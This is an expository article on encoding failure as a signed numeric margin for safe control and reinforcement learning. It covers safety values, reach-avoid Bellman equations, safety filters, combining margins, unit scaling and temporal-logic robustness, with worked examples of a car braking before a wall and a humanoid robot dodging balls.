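# Encoding failure as a numeric margin for learning systems

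## What a failure margin is and how a learner uses it

A failure margin is a function that assigns a number to every situation a machine can be in. The number is negative if the machine has failed and positive if it has not, and its size measures how deep in failure, or how far from it, the machine is. For a robot moving among furniture, the usual margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle. Engineers need such a function because the methods that train and check automatic controllers work on numbers, so a rule like "do not hit anything" must first be expressed numerically. The idea comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. Since the late 2010s it has also spread to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score.

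### States, actions and the failure set

A system's *state*, s, is a list of quantities that is enough to predict what the system will do next, given what its controller does. An *action*, u, is whatever the controller can set at each moment. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. The *dynamics*, f, give the next state, s′ = f(s, u).

A car driving straight at a wall makes a convenient example. Its state is two numbers, the distance d to the wall and the speed v. Its action is how hard it brakes, up to a maximum deceleration a. (Much of the reinforcement-learning literature writes a for the action; here that letter belongs to the brakes.)

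The *failure set* contains the states in which the failure has already happened. For the car, these are the states with d below zero, where the front bumper has gone past the surface of the wall. The failure margin ℓ(s) is negative inside that set and positive outside it, and for the car the obvious choice is ℓ(s) = d. This margin is a *signed distance*, meaning that its absolute value is the distance to the set's boundary and its sign shows which side of the boundary the state is on. Many tasks also have a *target set*, the states the designer wants the system to reach. Its margin, g(s), is positive inside the set and negative outside.

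Sign conventions vary across the literature. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) uses a function that is zero in every acceptable state and positive in every failed one. Other papers use negative values for acceptable states and positive values for failed ones. Below, a negative margin means failure, and formulas from work with the opposite convention appear with their signs flipped. A margin of exactly zero counts as not failed. Some papers count it as failed, but the difference matters only on the boundary.

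### Having failed and being bound to fail

Suppose the car is 8 m from the wall, moving towards it at 10 m/s, and can brake at 5 m/s². Its margin is +8, so it has not failed yet. But it needs v²/(2a) = 10 m to stop, so it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s even if the driver immediately brakes as hard as possible.

The *unsafe set* contains all the states from which the controller can no longer avoid failure, including the failure set itself. Control theory calls it the backward reachable tube. For the car, it is every state with d less than v²/(2a), which is 2.5 m at 5 m/s, 10 m at 10 m/s, and 40 m at 20 m/s. The remaining states form the *safe set*, from which the controller can avoid failure indefinitely. Unlike the failure set, the unsafe set depends on the brakes as well as on what the designer counts as failure.

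In *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005) count two aircraft as "in collision" when they are within five miles of each other horizontally, the separation American regulators require. The unsafe set around an aircraft then reaches many miles ahead of it and hardly at all behind, because aircraft only fly forwards. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) have a robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. If the arm pulls the bottom of the bag up too fast, the sweets will end up on the table even if it then slows down, although for a moment none has fallen out. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that breaks no rule now can lead to a state where catastrophe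 is unavoidable.

A controller that watches only ℓ reacts too late. The opposite mistake is to settle for a small region that is obviously safe. In their review *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) point out that a robot among furniture can avoid collisions forever by standing still, though some customers may find it useless. They also describe prototype self-driving cars that took the motorway off-ramp after failing to merge into moderately busy traffic. A designer wants the largest possible safe set, and finding it requires a calculation about the future.

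### The safety value

The calculation scores a whole future by its worst moment. Let the system start in state s and follow some policy through the states s₀ = s, s₁, s₂ and so on. The score of that future is the smallest margin it contains, min over t of ℓ(s_t). The *safety value* V(s) is the best such score that any policy can achieve:

V(s) = max over policies of min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t)

If V(s) is negative, every policy leads into the failure set sooner or later, so s is in the unsafe set. If V(s) is zero or more, some policy stays out for good. For the car the best policy is to brake fully, the closest approach comes when the car stops, and so V = d − v²/(2a). At 12 m and 10 m/s the value is +2, the gap left over after an emergency stop. At 8 m it is −2. (The model lets the car carry on through the wall, so −2 means that the driver needed two more metres.)

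Nobody could compute V by trying every policy over an endless future. The definition breaks, however, into one step and a remainder. The worst moment of a future is either the present moment or the worst moment of everything after it:

min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(s_t) = min{ ℓ(s), min over t ≥ 1 of ℓ(s_t) }

No choice of action can change the first term, since the system is already in s. The choice affects only the second term, so the maximum over policies moves inside the bracket and applies to that term alone. Once the controller has taken its first action, the best achievable value of what remains is by definition the safety value of the next state. This gives

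V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over u of V(f(s, u)) }

The equation sets the safety value of a state to the smaller of the state's own margin and the highest safety value among the states that one action can reach. It is a Bellman equation, meaning that it relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. Nakamura and colleagues use this form, as does recent work such as *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026).

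To solve it, one can start with V = ℓ, which is the right answer for a system with no future at all, and apply the right-hand side again and again. Each round adds one step of look-ahead. With steps of one second, the car at 10 m/s gives these values:

| Seconds of look-ahead | Value at 12 m | Value at 8 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 or more | 2 | −2 |

The car that starts at 8 m is still half a metre clear after one second of full braking, and its value doesn't become negative until the second round. The numbers don't change after that because the car has stopped.

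Real systems also face disturbances the controller does not choose, such as wind, a wet road or another driver. The standard treatment assumes an imaginary opponent picks the worst disturbance within stated limits, so the inner term becomes a maximum over actions of a minimum over disturbances. If the road can reduce the car's braking to between 3 and 5 m/s², the opponent picks 3, and the unsafe distance at 10 m/s grows from 10 m to nearly 17 m.

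A learner can use the same equation without knowing the dynamics. It keeps an estimate Q(s, u) of the safety value when the system takes action u first and acts as safely as it can afterwards. Each time it sees the system go from s to s′ under u, it moves that estimate a little towards

min{ ℓ(s), max over u′ of Q(s′, u′) }

The states come from experience and the Q on the right is the learner's own current estimate, so a person has to supply only ℓ. But a constant function lower than every value of ℓ also satisfies the equation, so a learner that starts from arbitrary guesses may settle on a wrong answer. The usual remedy is a *discount factor*, γ, a number below 1 that gives later events less weight and makes the updates converge.

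### Reaching a target without failing first

A parked car never hits the wall and never delivers anyone either. The *reach-avoid problem* is the task of reaching the target set without first entering the failure set, and it needs both margins. A future now scores well if at some time t the target margin is high and the failure margin has been high at every moment up to t:

score = max over t of min{ g(s_t), min over k ≤ t of ℓ(s_k) }

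The score is positive only if the system gets inside the target set with a clean record. The same one-step argument as before turns this into an equation for the best achievable score:

V_RA(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max{ g(s), max over u of V_RA(f(s, u)) } }

The inner maximum is a choice between counting the target as reached now and continuing in case a better outcome follows. The outer minimum makes a failure permanent, because once ℓ has gone negative, no later success can bring the score back up.

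Solving the reach and avoid problems separately and keeping the states that pass both tests can give the wrong set of states. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) gives two reasons, and the car illustrates both. First, a state can pass both tests even though no single policy passes both. If the target is on the far side of the wall, a car 30 m away can stop in time or (in the model) drive through the wall to the target, but no policy does both. Second, a state can fail the avoid test and still solve the reach-avoid problem. If the target is instead the region within 2 m of the near side, with g(s) = 2 − d, a car at 8 m and 10 m/s is in the unsafe set but scores +1, because it passes the point 1 m from the wall before it crashes. That score is correct for the target as defined, so a designer who wants the car to park has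 to include a low speed in the target set too.

Reach-avoid is one of several tasks of this kind. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026) list five standard ones in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, one of which is to be in a given set at a fixed final time. They score each task by minima and maxima of margins along the path.

### Costs and budgets

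Most reinforcement learning handles safety differently, using a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model of a learner's world, consisting of states, actions, probabilities for the next state, and a reward at each step. The constrained version adds a *cost*, a second number assigned to each step, and a *budget*, a limit on the expected total cost. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward that stays within the budget. The cost might be 1 for every step in the failure set and 0 for every other step.

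Summing a learner's margins can rank trips differently from taking their minimum. Suppose one car's distances from the wall on successive steps are 5, 5, 5 and −1 m, while another stays 3 m away throughout. The sums are 14 and 12, so a learner that maximised the sum would prefer the crash, whereas the minima are −1 and 3, so one that maximised the minimum would prefer the safe trip. Adding a separate cost for crashing fixes this, but an expected total still averages over trips. If the car hits the wall once in a thousand trips, at a cost of 1 per collision, its expected cost is 0.001 per trip, well within a budget of 0.01, yet the minimum on the bad trip is negative however many good trips there are. A car that touches the wall for an instant and one that scrapes along it for a minute can have the same minimum, in which case only the sum distinguishes them. The expected-cost and minimum-margin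 methods accept the same policies when the cost is zero everywhere outside the failure set and the budget is exactly zero. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about methods built on expected cumulative cost, which learn task and safety together but satisfy the constraint only on average. Their method trains one policy on a value that combines summed reward with a cap set by a worst-moment safety value.

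### Where the ideas came from

The idea of replacing a yes-or-no outcome with a number predates both traditions. Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician who worked at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s and 60s, studied games in which a pursuer tries to catch an evader. According to Hsu, Hu and Fisac, he showed that one can replace the question of whether the pursuer wins with a game over the closest distance between the two, which the pursuer tries to reduce and the evader tries to increase. The best strategies for this game are also best for the original one. A safety value with a worst-case opponent comes from a game of this kind, in which the controller is the evader and the failure set takes the place of the pursuer.

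Mitchell and colleagues turned the idea into a general computational tool. They proved that the unsafe set over a given time horizon consists of the states where the solution of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, a partial differential equation, is zero or less. They then solved the equation on a grid covering the state space, using level set methods, which were developed for tracking moving surfaces. The approach is called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, after the equation. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, extended it to reach-avoid problems with general nonlinear dynamics. The method is limited by the size of the grid, which grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Mitchell and colleagues found that it handled one to three variables easily and was slow but feasible with four or five, but a walking robot has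 far more.

Constrained decision processes developed separately, around problems such as keeping network delays short and throughput high. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) gave a unified treatment of a controller that minimises one cost subject to limits on others. The framework is not specific to safety. It suited reinforcement learning because costs add up over time just as rewards do.

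*Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) combined the two lines of work. It argued that an additive payoff is "unsuitable for reasoning about safety" and replaced it with the minimum over time. With discounting, ordinary learning algorithms could then approximate V from experience. The paper checked the learned values against analytic and grid solutions where those existed, then moved to simulated systems with up to 18 state variables. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) avoided the grid differently, by training a neural network to satisfy the differential equation itself, on problems with nine and ten variables. The survey by Ganai and colleagues lists later learned systems with as many as 112 variables, most of them readings from a laser scanner. Neural networks can handle more variables than a grid, but their output,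 unlike a grid solution, is not accurate to within a known numerical error.

### What a safety filter does with the safety value

A *safety filter* is a monitor that sits between a controller and the machine and replaces a proposed action when the safety value shows that it leads to failure. The controller underneath, which might be a learned policy or a person with a joystick, pursues the task and can ignore safety altogether. In the simplest design the filter takes the proposed action u_task and computes the value of the state that would follow:

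- if V(f(s, u_task)) ≥ 0, the machine carries out u_task;
- otherwise it carries out the action with the highest V(f(s, u)).

At 25 m and 10 m/s, the car can hold its speed for another second and be at 15 m with a value of +5, so the filter does nothing. At 12 m, holding speed for a second would put it at 2 m with a value of −8, so the filter brakes. If the car starts in the safe set, V is exact and the dynamics are right, the filter always has a safe action available. This is because when V(s) is zero or more, both terms in the equation for V are zero or more, and the second term is the value of the best next state.

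Some filters check the current state instead and leave the controller alone while V(s) is positive. That works if the filter can react instantly, but *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) shows that it can fail when the filter acts only at intervals. The car at 12 m has a value of +2, so such a filter lets it hold its speed, and one second later the car can no longer stop in time. Practitioners often switch early by some hand-tuned amount. Borquez computes the amount by treating the unsafe set as a new failure set and finding every state from which the worst possible actions could enter it within one interval. If the car can hold its speed but not accelerate, this adds vΔt to the stopping distance, where Δt is the interval. At 10 m/s, the filter therefore has to switch at 11 m if it acts ten times a second and at 20 m if it acts once a second.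 In Borquez's simulation of a small robot steering among round obstacles, with an update every 0.2 seconds, the robot hit an obstacle when the filter switched at the true boundary and avoided the obstacles when it switched at the expanded one. Filters with a learned value often switch at a threshold too. The one in *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) replaces a walking robot's velocity command whenever the estimated value of that command falls below a set number.

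A filter that steps in only when the next action would leave the safe set is called *least restrictive*. It lets the filter handle safety while the controller handles the task. Hsu, Hu and Fisac show that a controller trained for the task alone behind a perfect filter can still reach the best task performance that safety permits. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) compares the filtered environment to a bubble-wrapped one, in which the learner can try anything without breaking the machine. In practice, when the controller keeps choosing actions that would leave the safe set, the abrupt switching can make a machine jerk back and forth at the set's edge. Other designs therefore replace the proposed action with the closest permitted one.

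Exact values can be computed only for small systems, and Hsu, Hu and Fisac state that a filter built on a neural network's estimate of V has no guarantee of its own. Even an exact V covers only the failures encoded in ℓ. For example, with ℓ = d, the filter will always stop the car short of the wall but will not brake for a cyclist standing in between.

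## From a stated failure to a set of states

A car that brakes for a wall but not for a cyclist has the right safety value for the wrong failure set. Its designer started with a requirement such as "do not hit anyone", but left out collisions with cyclists when specifying the failure states, where the margin d is below zero.

A formal version of a stated failure can still leave open which states count as failures. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), a method for training several agents together, turns "Always avoid a collision between payload and obstacles" into a formula requiring that, at every moment from time 0 to time 5, a function of the two positions does not indicate a collision. The formula specifies the period and the objects, but whoever writes the function must still define a collision.

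### Choosing the variables

A failure can be written as a set of states only if the state contains enough information to tell whether the failure has occurred. If the state is just d and v, no set of states corresponds to "has hit a cyclist", so the designer has to add the cyclist's position. The state also has to include the cyclist's velocity. The failure set doesn't depend on velocity, but the safety value depends on future states, which can't be predicted without it.

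The failure set often depends on far fewer variables than the state contains. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues tested their reach-avoid method on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft whose six state variables are two position coordinates, an angle, and the rates of change of all three. Their failure margin depends only on position. It is the signed distance from the lander's centre to the boundary of the free space, formed by the moon's surface and the sides and top of the screen. A lander that drifts gently into the ground therefore gets the same margin as one that plunges into it. Because the margin is measured from the centre, a leg can touch the surface while the margin is still positive, unless the designer raises the boundary by the size of the lander.

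The available sensors further limit which states can count as failure. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) defined a failure margin for a humanoid robot that has to stay upright while balls fly at it. In simulation, the margin depends on the height of the robot's base, its tilt, its distance from the ball, and whether the ball is touching it. The physical robot supplied no contact signal, so they counted any ball within 0.3 m as a hit. They also dropped height from the physical robot's margin, so a robot that sinks to its knees with its back straight no longer counts as having fallen. Because the motion-capture cameras tracked the ball and the robot's base, a ball that narrowly misses the body can count as a hit, and one that strikes an outstretched hand may not.

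### Events and permanence

Position readings will show that two aircraft are within five miles of each other, because they stay that close for a while, but they can miss a ball hitting a robot. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, the balls start at 3 to 6 m/s. At 6 m/s, a ball travels 12 cm between the readings of a controller that runs 50 times a second, so it can hit the robot and bounce away without any reading showing the two overlapping. A separate contact signal, like the one in their simulator, can register the hit without relying on positions.

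If the failure happened further in the past, such as driving through a red light, it can't be detected from the current positions of the car and the lights. The usual solution is to add a flag, a state variable that changes from 0 to 1 when the event happens and then stays at 1. A running total, such as the money a shopping agent has left to spend, can also track the relevant history.

Any future failure counts against the safety value, even if the system later recovers, but past failures don't. Once the ball has hit the robot and bounced away, the value is computed from the new state and can be positive. This is usually what the designer of a safety filter wants, since a robot that has just been hit still has to avoid falling over. If a flag held the margin at −1 permanently after the hit, all the robot's actions would score equally badly.

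Learners that add up rewards have no such built-in permanence, so designers often create it by ending the training episode at the moment of failure. Hsu and colleagues tried this on a simulated particle that had to get past two thin obstacles to reach a target. When episodes continued after a collision, the summing learner found correct routes only from starting points near the target. When a collision ended the episode, it did better, especially at the sides, but still hit the obstacles from the central region. The reach-avoid learner got the right outcome almost everywhere. An event can also count as a failure without ending the episode. Chen and colleagues ended an episode if something pressed on the robot's torso with more than 1 N, except for balls that struck above 0.4 m, even though their margin counts any ball strike as a failure.

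### Failure or poor performance

Some undesirable things don't belong in the failure set. Chen and colleagues trained their robot to walk with a reward of more than a dozen terms, including penalties for joint torque, abrupt changes of command and sliding feet, but they left these penalties out of the failure margin. A useful test is whether the designer would accept a little more of the bad thing in exchange for better performance. A designer would plainly accept more torque on those terms, which a sum of rewards allows but a minimum over time does not. If they had put high torque in the failure set, the robot might have had no permitted way to catch itself after a push.

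The same quantity can appear in both the reward, which shapes what the policy does, and the failure margin, which is used to judge the result. In one study, a ball strike lowers the walking policy's reward by 1 point in simulation and by 20 in the version for the physical robot, and it also makes the failure margin negative.

A requirement to get something done, such as "deliver the parcel", defines a target set. Without a deadline, there is no moment at which the robot has failed, only states in which it has not yet delivered the parcel. If there is a deadline, a clock can be added to the state, and the failure set then contains every state in which time has run out and the parcel is still on board.

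### Combining several failures

Most systems can fail in more than one way. If any one failure is enough, the combined margin is the minimum of the individual margins, which is negative whenever one of them is, and the set of failure states is the union of the individual failure sets. If the system fails only when all the conditions hold at once, the combined margin is the maximum, which is negative only when all of them are, and the set of failure states is the intersection.

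Hsu and colleagues have an example of the "any" kind, a game between two simulated cars. The attacker tries to reach the middle of a ring and fails if it leaves the ring or if the defender comes within capture range. With the ring's radius at 1, the capture range at 0.25, and p_A and p_D for the two positions measured from the centre, the attacker's failure margin is

ℓ = min{ 1 − |p_A|, |p_A − p_D| − 0.25 }

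If the attacker is 0.6 from the centre and 0.5 from the defender, the two terms are 0.4 and 0.25. The margin is the smaller term, 0.25, so the defender is the nearer danger.

A rectangular obstacle needs both operations. The point-particle problem, the running example in the same paper, has a particle that always moves upwards and can steer only left and right. It must reach a target box without touching three obstacle boxes or leaving a rectangular area. To be inside a box, the particle must be within its width and within its height, and this is an "all at once" condition. For a box centred at (p_x, p_y) with width L_x and height L_y, the margin is therefore

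ℓ_box = max{ |x − p_x| − L_x/2, |y − p_y| − L_y/2 }

Leaving the surrounding area takes only one coordinate out of range, so its margin is a minimum with the terms reversed:

ℓ_area = min{ L_x/2 − |x − p_x|, L_y/2 − |y − p_y| }

where the centre and lengths are now those of the area. The whole failure margin is the minimum of ℓ_area and the three box margins. The target margin has the same form as ℓ_area, since the particle is in the target only when both coordinates are in range.

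Take an obstacle centred at the origin, 2 m wide and 1 m high, and a particle at (1.5, 0.2). The terms are 0.5 and −0.3. Their maximum is 0.5, which is correct because the particle is half a metre to the right of the box. Their minimum is −0.3, which would wrongly count as a failure. Using the minimum turns the box into a cross made of a vertical strip as wide as the box and a horizontal strip as high as the box, both running across the whole area. The obstacle formula printed in the paper uses the minimum, presumably a misprint, as the text describes boxes. This mistake is easy to make when sign conventions differ, and testing a point beside the obstacle as well as one inside it catches it quickly.

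### Mixed units

Minimum and maximum compare numbers, and the numbers may be in different units. Chen and colleagues count the humanoid as fallen when its base is below 0.2 m or its tilt exceeds π/4 (about 0.785 radians, or 45°). Suppose the base is at 0.40 m and the tilt is 0.55 radians. Which failure is closer depends on the units:

| Units | Height margin | Tilt margin | Combined (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
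| metres and radians | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20, from height |
| centimetres and radians | 20 | 0.24 | 0.24, from tilt |
| metres and degrees | 0.20 | 13.5 | 0.20, from height |
| each as a share of its range | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.30, from tilt |

The last row follows the paper's definition, which divides the height margin by 0.45 m (the distance between the limit and the normal standing height of 0.65 m) and the tilt margin by 0.785 radians (the angle between upright and the limit).

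All four rows describe the same failure set, because multiplying a component by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The unsafe set is also the same if it is calculated exactly. But the scaling changes the size of the margin, and therefore which action a learner rates as safest and where a nonzero threshold takes effect.

The maximum has the same problem. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, consider the rule that a car's speed must be above 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 revolutions per minute. Breaking the rule requires both a fast engine and a slow car, so the margin is max{4000 − rpm, speed − 20}. At 3,000 rpm and a speed of 10, the terms are 1,000 and −10, so the speed has no influence on the result. In revolutions per hour, the first term would be 60,000. Zhang and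 colleagues study programs that search for failures by changing the inputs to lower the margin, and such a program gets no information from a term that never determines the margin. They therefore keep the terms separate. Their search works on one term at a time and learns which one is yielding more progress. In their experiments, changing the units had almost no effect on the search.

The more common remedy is to make every component dimensionless before combining them. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (2026) warns that a value combined from mixed units lacks a direct physical interpretation, and suggests dividing signals and thresholds by known operating bounds. *SAFTER* (2026), a safety filter, divides its margins on forward, sideways and turning speed by fixed reference scales of 2 m/s, 1 m/s and 1 rad/s. The choice of scale affects which state counts as closer to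 failure. Dividing by the permitted range, for example, treats a robot that has used up 70% of its permitted tilt as being in more trouble than one that has sunk through 56% of its permitted drop. The arithmetic doesn't justify that ranking, though an engineer may have other good reasons for it.

When a smooth function replaces the minimum, the choice of units can change the sign of the result as well as the emphasis on each component. Learners that follow gradients often use a smooth function because the true minimum responds to only one component at a time. A common choice is −(1/k) log Σ exp(−kℓᵢ), which approaches the minimum from below as k grows. With k = 10 and two margins of 0.05 m, it gives −0.02, which wrongly indicates a failure. With the same k and the same margins in centimetres, it gives 4.93, which correctly indicates no failure.

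### The humanoid signal in full

The complete margin of Chen and colleagues is the minimum of four components. With their signs reversed, so that negative means failure, these are:

- height: (h − 0.2)/0.45, where h is the height of the base in metres;
- tilt: (π/4 − ψ)/(π/4), where ψ is the angle from upright;
- distance: (d − d_min)/d_min, cut off at 1 above and at 0 below, where d is the distance to the ball;
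- contact: −1 if the ball is hitting the robot and +1 otherwise.

For example, if the minimum distance d_min is 0.5 m, a ball 0.75 m away gives (0.75 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.5. Any distance beyond 1 m gives 1, and any distance below 0.5 m gives 0. The table shows one throw, in which the robot is standing normally, with a tilt of 0.1 radians, until the ball knocks it off balance.

| Moment | Height | Tilt | Distance | Contact | Margin |
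|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ball at 2 m | 1 | 0.87 | 1 | 1 | 0.87 |
| ball at 0.75 m | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| ball at 0.4 m | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ball hits | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| ball back at 1.5 m, base at 0.6 m, tilt 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.24 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |

The upper cut-off keeps the distance on the same scale as the contact component but never changes the combined margin, because the contact component is never above 1 either. The lower cut-off prevents distance alone from signalling a failure, so a near miss scores 0 and only a hit scores below 0. The drawback is that the margin doesn't show how close the ball has come in the last half metre, then jumps from 0 to −1 at contact. In the final row the margin is positive again, because the signal has no flag, and it now reflects the danger of a fall. How well a network can learn a safety value from such a signal depends on the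 signal's shape as well as its sign.

### Rules about order and timing

Some failures can't be detected from any single state, however many variables it has. "Do not enter the junction until other traffic can see you" constrains the order of events, and "if the pressure drops, restore it within two seconds" constrains their timing. Engineers write such rules in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language that combines statements about measured quantities using "not", "and", "or", "always", "eventually" and "until", with time limits attached.

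Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, showed how to turn a rule in a closely related logic into a margin for a whole trajectory, which they call its robustness. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, set out the version for signal temporal logic and gave an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of readings. A basic statement such as "x is at least 10" becomes a number that is positive when it is true, here x − 10. The rest follows by substitution, writing ρ(φ, t) for the margin of rule φ at time t:

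| Rule | Margin at time t |
|---|---|
| not φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ and ψ | min{ ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) } |
| φ or ψ | max{ ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t) } |
| always φ, from a to b | minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b |
| eventually φ, from a to b | maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same times |
| φ until ψ, from a to b | maximum over the same times t′ of min{ ρ(ψ, t′), minimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t to t′ } |

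These are the operations used above for combining failures, extended over time. "Always not failed" gives the minimum of ℓ along the path, which is the score behind the safety value. "Not failed until at the target", with no time limit, gives the reach-avoid score. The junction rule also has this form, with the junction as the failure set and the visible positions as the target set. Hsu and colleagues use a similar case to show why the order of reaching the two sets matters. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), for example, still uses these definitions.

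Fainekos and Pappas open with the rule that if a signal drops below −10, it must rise above 10 within 2 time units. Rewritten with "or", it requires that at all times the signal is above −10 or that it eventually exceeds 10 within the next 2 units. The margin at time t is therefore the larger of x_t + 10 and the highest value of x − 10 from t to t + 2. Take six readings, one per time unit:

| Time | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
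|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal x | 0 | −12 | 4 | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| Above −10 (x + 10) | 10 | −2 | 14 | 23 | 15 | 10 |
| Recovery within 2 units | −6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | −5 | −10 |
| Larger of the two | 10 | 3 | 14 | 23 | 15 | 10 |

"Always" takes the minimum of the last row, so the trajectory satisfies the rule with a margin of 3. Only the drop at time 1 tests the rule, and the signal satisfies it by reaching 13 at time 3. If it had reached only 9, the entry at time 1 would be the larger of −2 and −1, and the trajectory would violate the rule with a margin of −1.

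Fainekos and Pappas prove that if every reading shifts by less than the size of the margin, the trajectory's pass or fail result stays the same. The margin never overstates how much disturbance the trajectory would tolerate, but it can understate it. In one of their examples, the signal sits at 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The two ranges together cover everything from −2 to 2, so the signal is 2 away from violating the rule. The margin is only 1, because it is the maximum of the two ranges' separate margins, which are both 1. Similarly, a particle 1 m beyond a corner of the obstacle box in both directions gets a margin of 1, although the corner is 1.41 m away. The margin is exact for a trajectory that satisfies a rule made only of "and" and "always", which covers the simple case of avoiding several failure sets.

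This margin scores a trajectory, while ℓ(s) scores a single state. During a trial, a learner has only part of the trajectory. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) deals with this by keeping an interval that must contain the final margin. If the signal above always lies between −20 and 20, then after two readings the final margin could be anywhere from −10 to 10. After the fourth reading, it can be no higher than 3, but a late drop could still bring it to −10.

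The alternative is to put the memory into the state. For the recovery rule, it is enough to add a timer c that starts when the signal drops and resets when it recovers. The failure set is then every state with c above 2. The obvious margin, 2 − c, measures the time left but ignores the signal's level, so at the same c, a signal that has climbed back to 9 gets the same value as one still at −12. The margin of 3 in the worked example, by contrast, would be the same if the recovery had come a unit earlier. More complicated rules need an automaton, a small machine that tracks which stage of the rule the system has reached, which multiplies the number of states to learn about. In *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) avoid the automaton for two common rules: reaching two different targets, and reaching one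 target while avoiding failure both before and after. They prove that each rule breaks down into reach, avoid and reach-avoid problems that already have Bellman equations.

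## From a set of states to a signed number

After turning a rule into a set of states, with any timers and flags it needs, the designer still has to choose a function that is negative inside the set and positive outside it. Infinitely many functions qualify, and any of them would work if a computer could solve the safety problem exactly. But learning systems rely on discounting, averages and neural networks, so the choice can determine whether a state that is bound to end in failure gets a negative or a positive value.

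### Several shapes for one wall

For the car and the wall, the signed distance is ℓ = d. A *clipped* distance stops changing at some limit L, so that ℓ = min{max{d, −L}, L}. A *squashing* function, usually the hyperbolic tangent, levels off gradually instead. tanh(x) is close to x when x is small and flattens out at −1 and 1. The crudest margin is +1 outside the failure set and −1 inside. A one-sided margin is zero outside the failure set.

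| Margin | 2 m past the surface | 0.5 m away | 8 m away | 40 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed distance | −2 | 0.5 | 8 | 40 |
| Clipped at 2 m | −2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| tanh(d/5) | −0.38 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Plus or minus one | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One-sided | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each shape has a practical reason. In *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018), Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues clip the signed distance because their grid covers a bounded region, and they note that L is usually the largest value on that grid. A yes-or-no signal, such as the one from the humanoid's contact sensor, can only have two values. The cost in the survey by Ganai and colleagues is one-sided, with the sign reversed.

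El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, use tanh to bound the margin's size and slope, as their proofs require. To keep a simulated car out of a disc of radius r, they use ℓ = tanh((ρ² − r²)/α), where ρ is the car's distance from the disc's centre. With r = 0.5 and α = 10, ℓ is −0.025 at the centre and 0.99 at a distance of 5 m. The margin for the worst possible failure is therefore about forty times closer to zero than the margin for an ordinary safe position.

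### Why the shape makes no difference in the exact problem

Take a deterministic system, no discounting and an exact solution. Let φ be an increasing function with φ(0) = 0, such as φ(x) = tanh(x/5), and replace the margin ℓ by φ(ℓ). Because φ keeps numbers in order, the smaller of two numbers is still the smaller one afterwards:

φ(min{a, b}) = min{φ(a), φ(b)}, and likewise φ(max{a, b}) = max{φ(a), φ(b)}

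The score of a future is the minimum of its margins, so the new score is φ of the old one. The safety value is the maximum of those scores over policies, so the new safety value is likewise φ(V(s)). It has the same sign as V(s) and ranks the available actions in the same order. The car at 12 m and 10 m/s, whose value was 2, now has the value tanh(0.4) = 0.38.

Clipping and the plus-or-minus-one margin aren't strictly increasing, since they give many different distances the same number. But they never reverse the order of two distances, and they keep the sign, so the argument still works for the unsafe set. Both lose detail, however. With the plus-or-minus-one margin, every action that leaves the car able to stop has the value 1, so a filter that looks for the best action has no basis for choosing among them.

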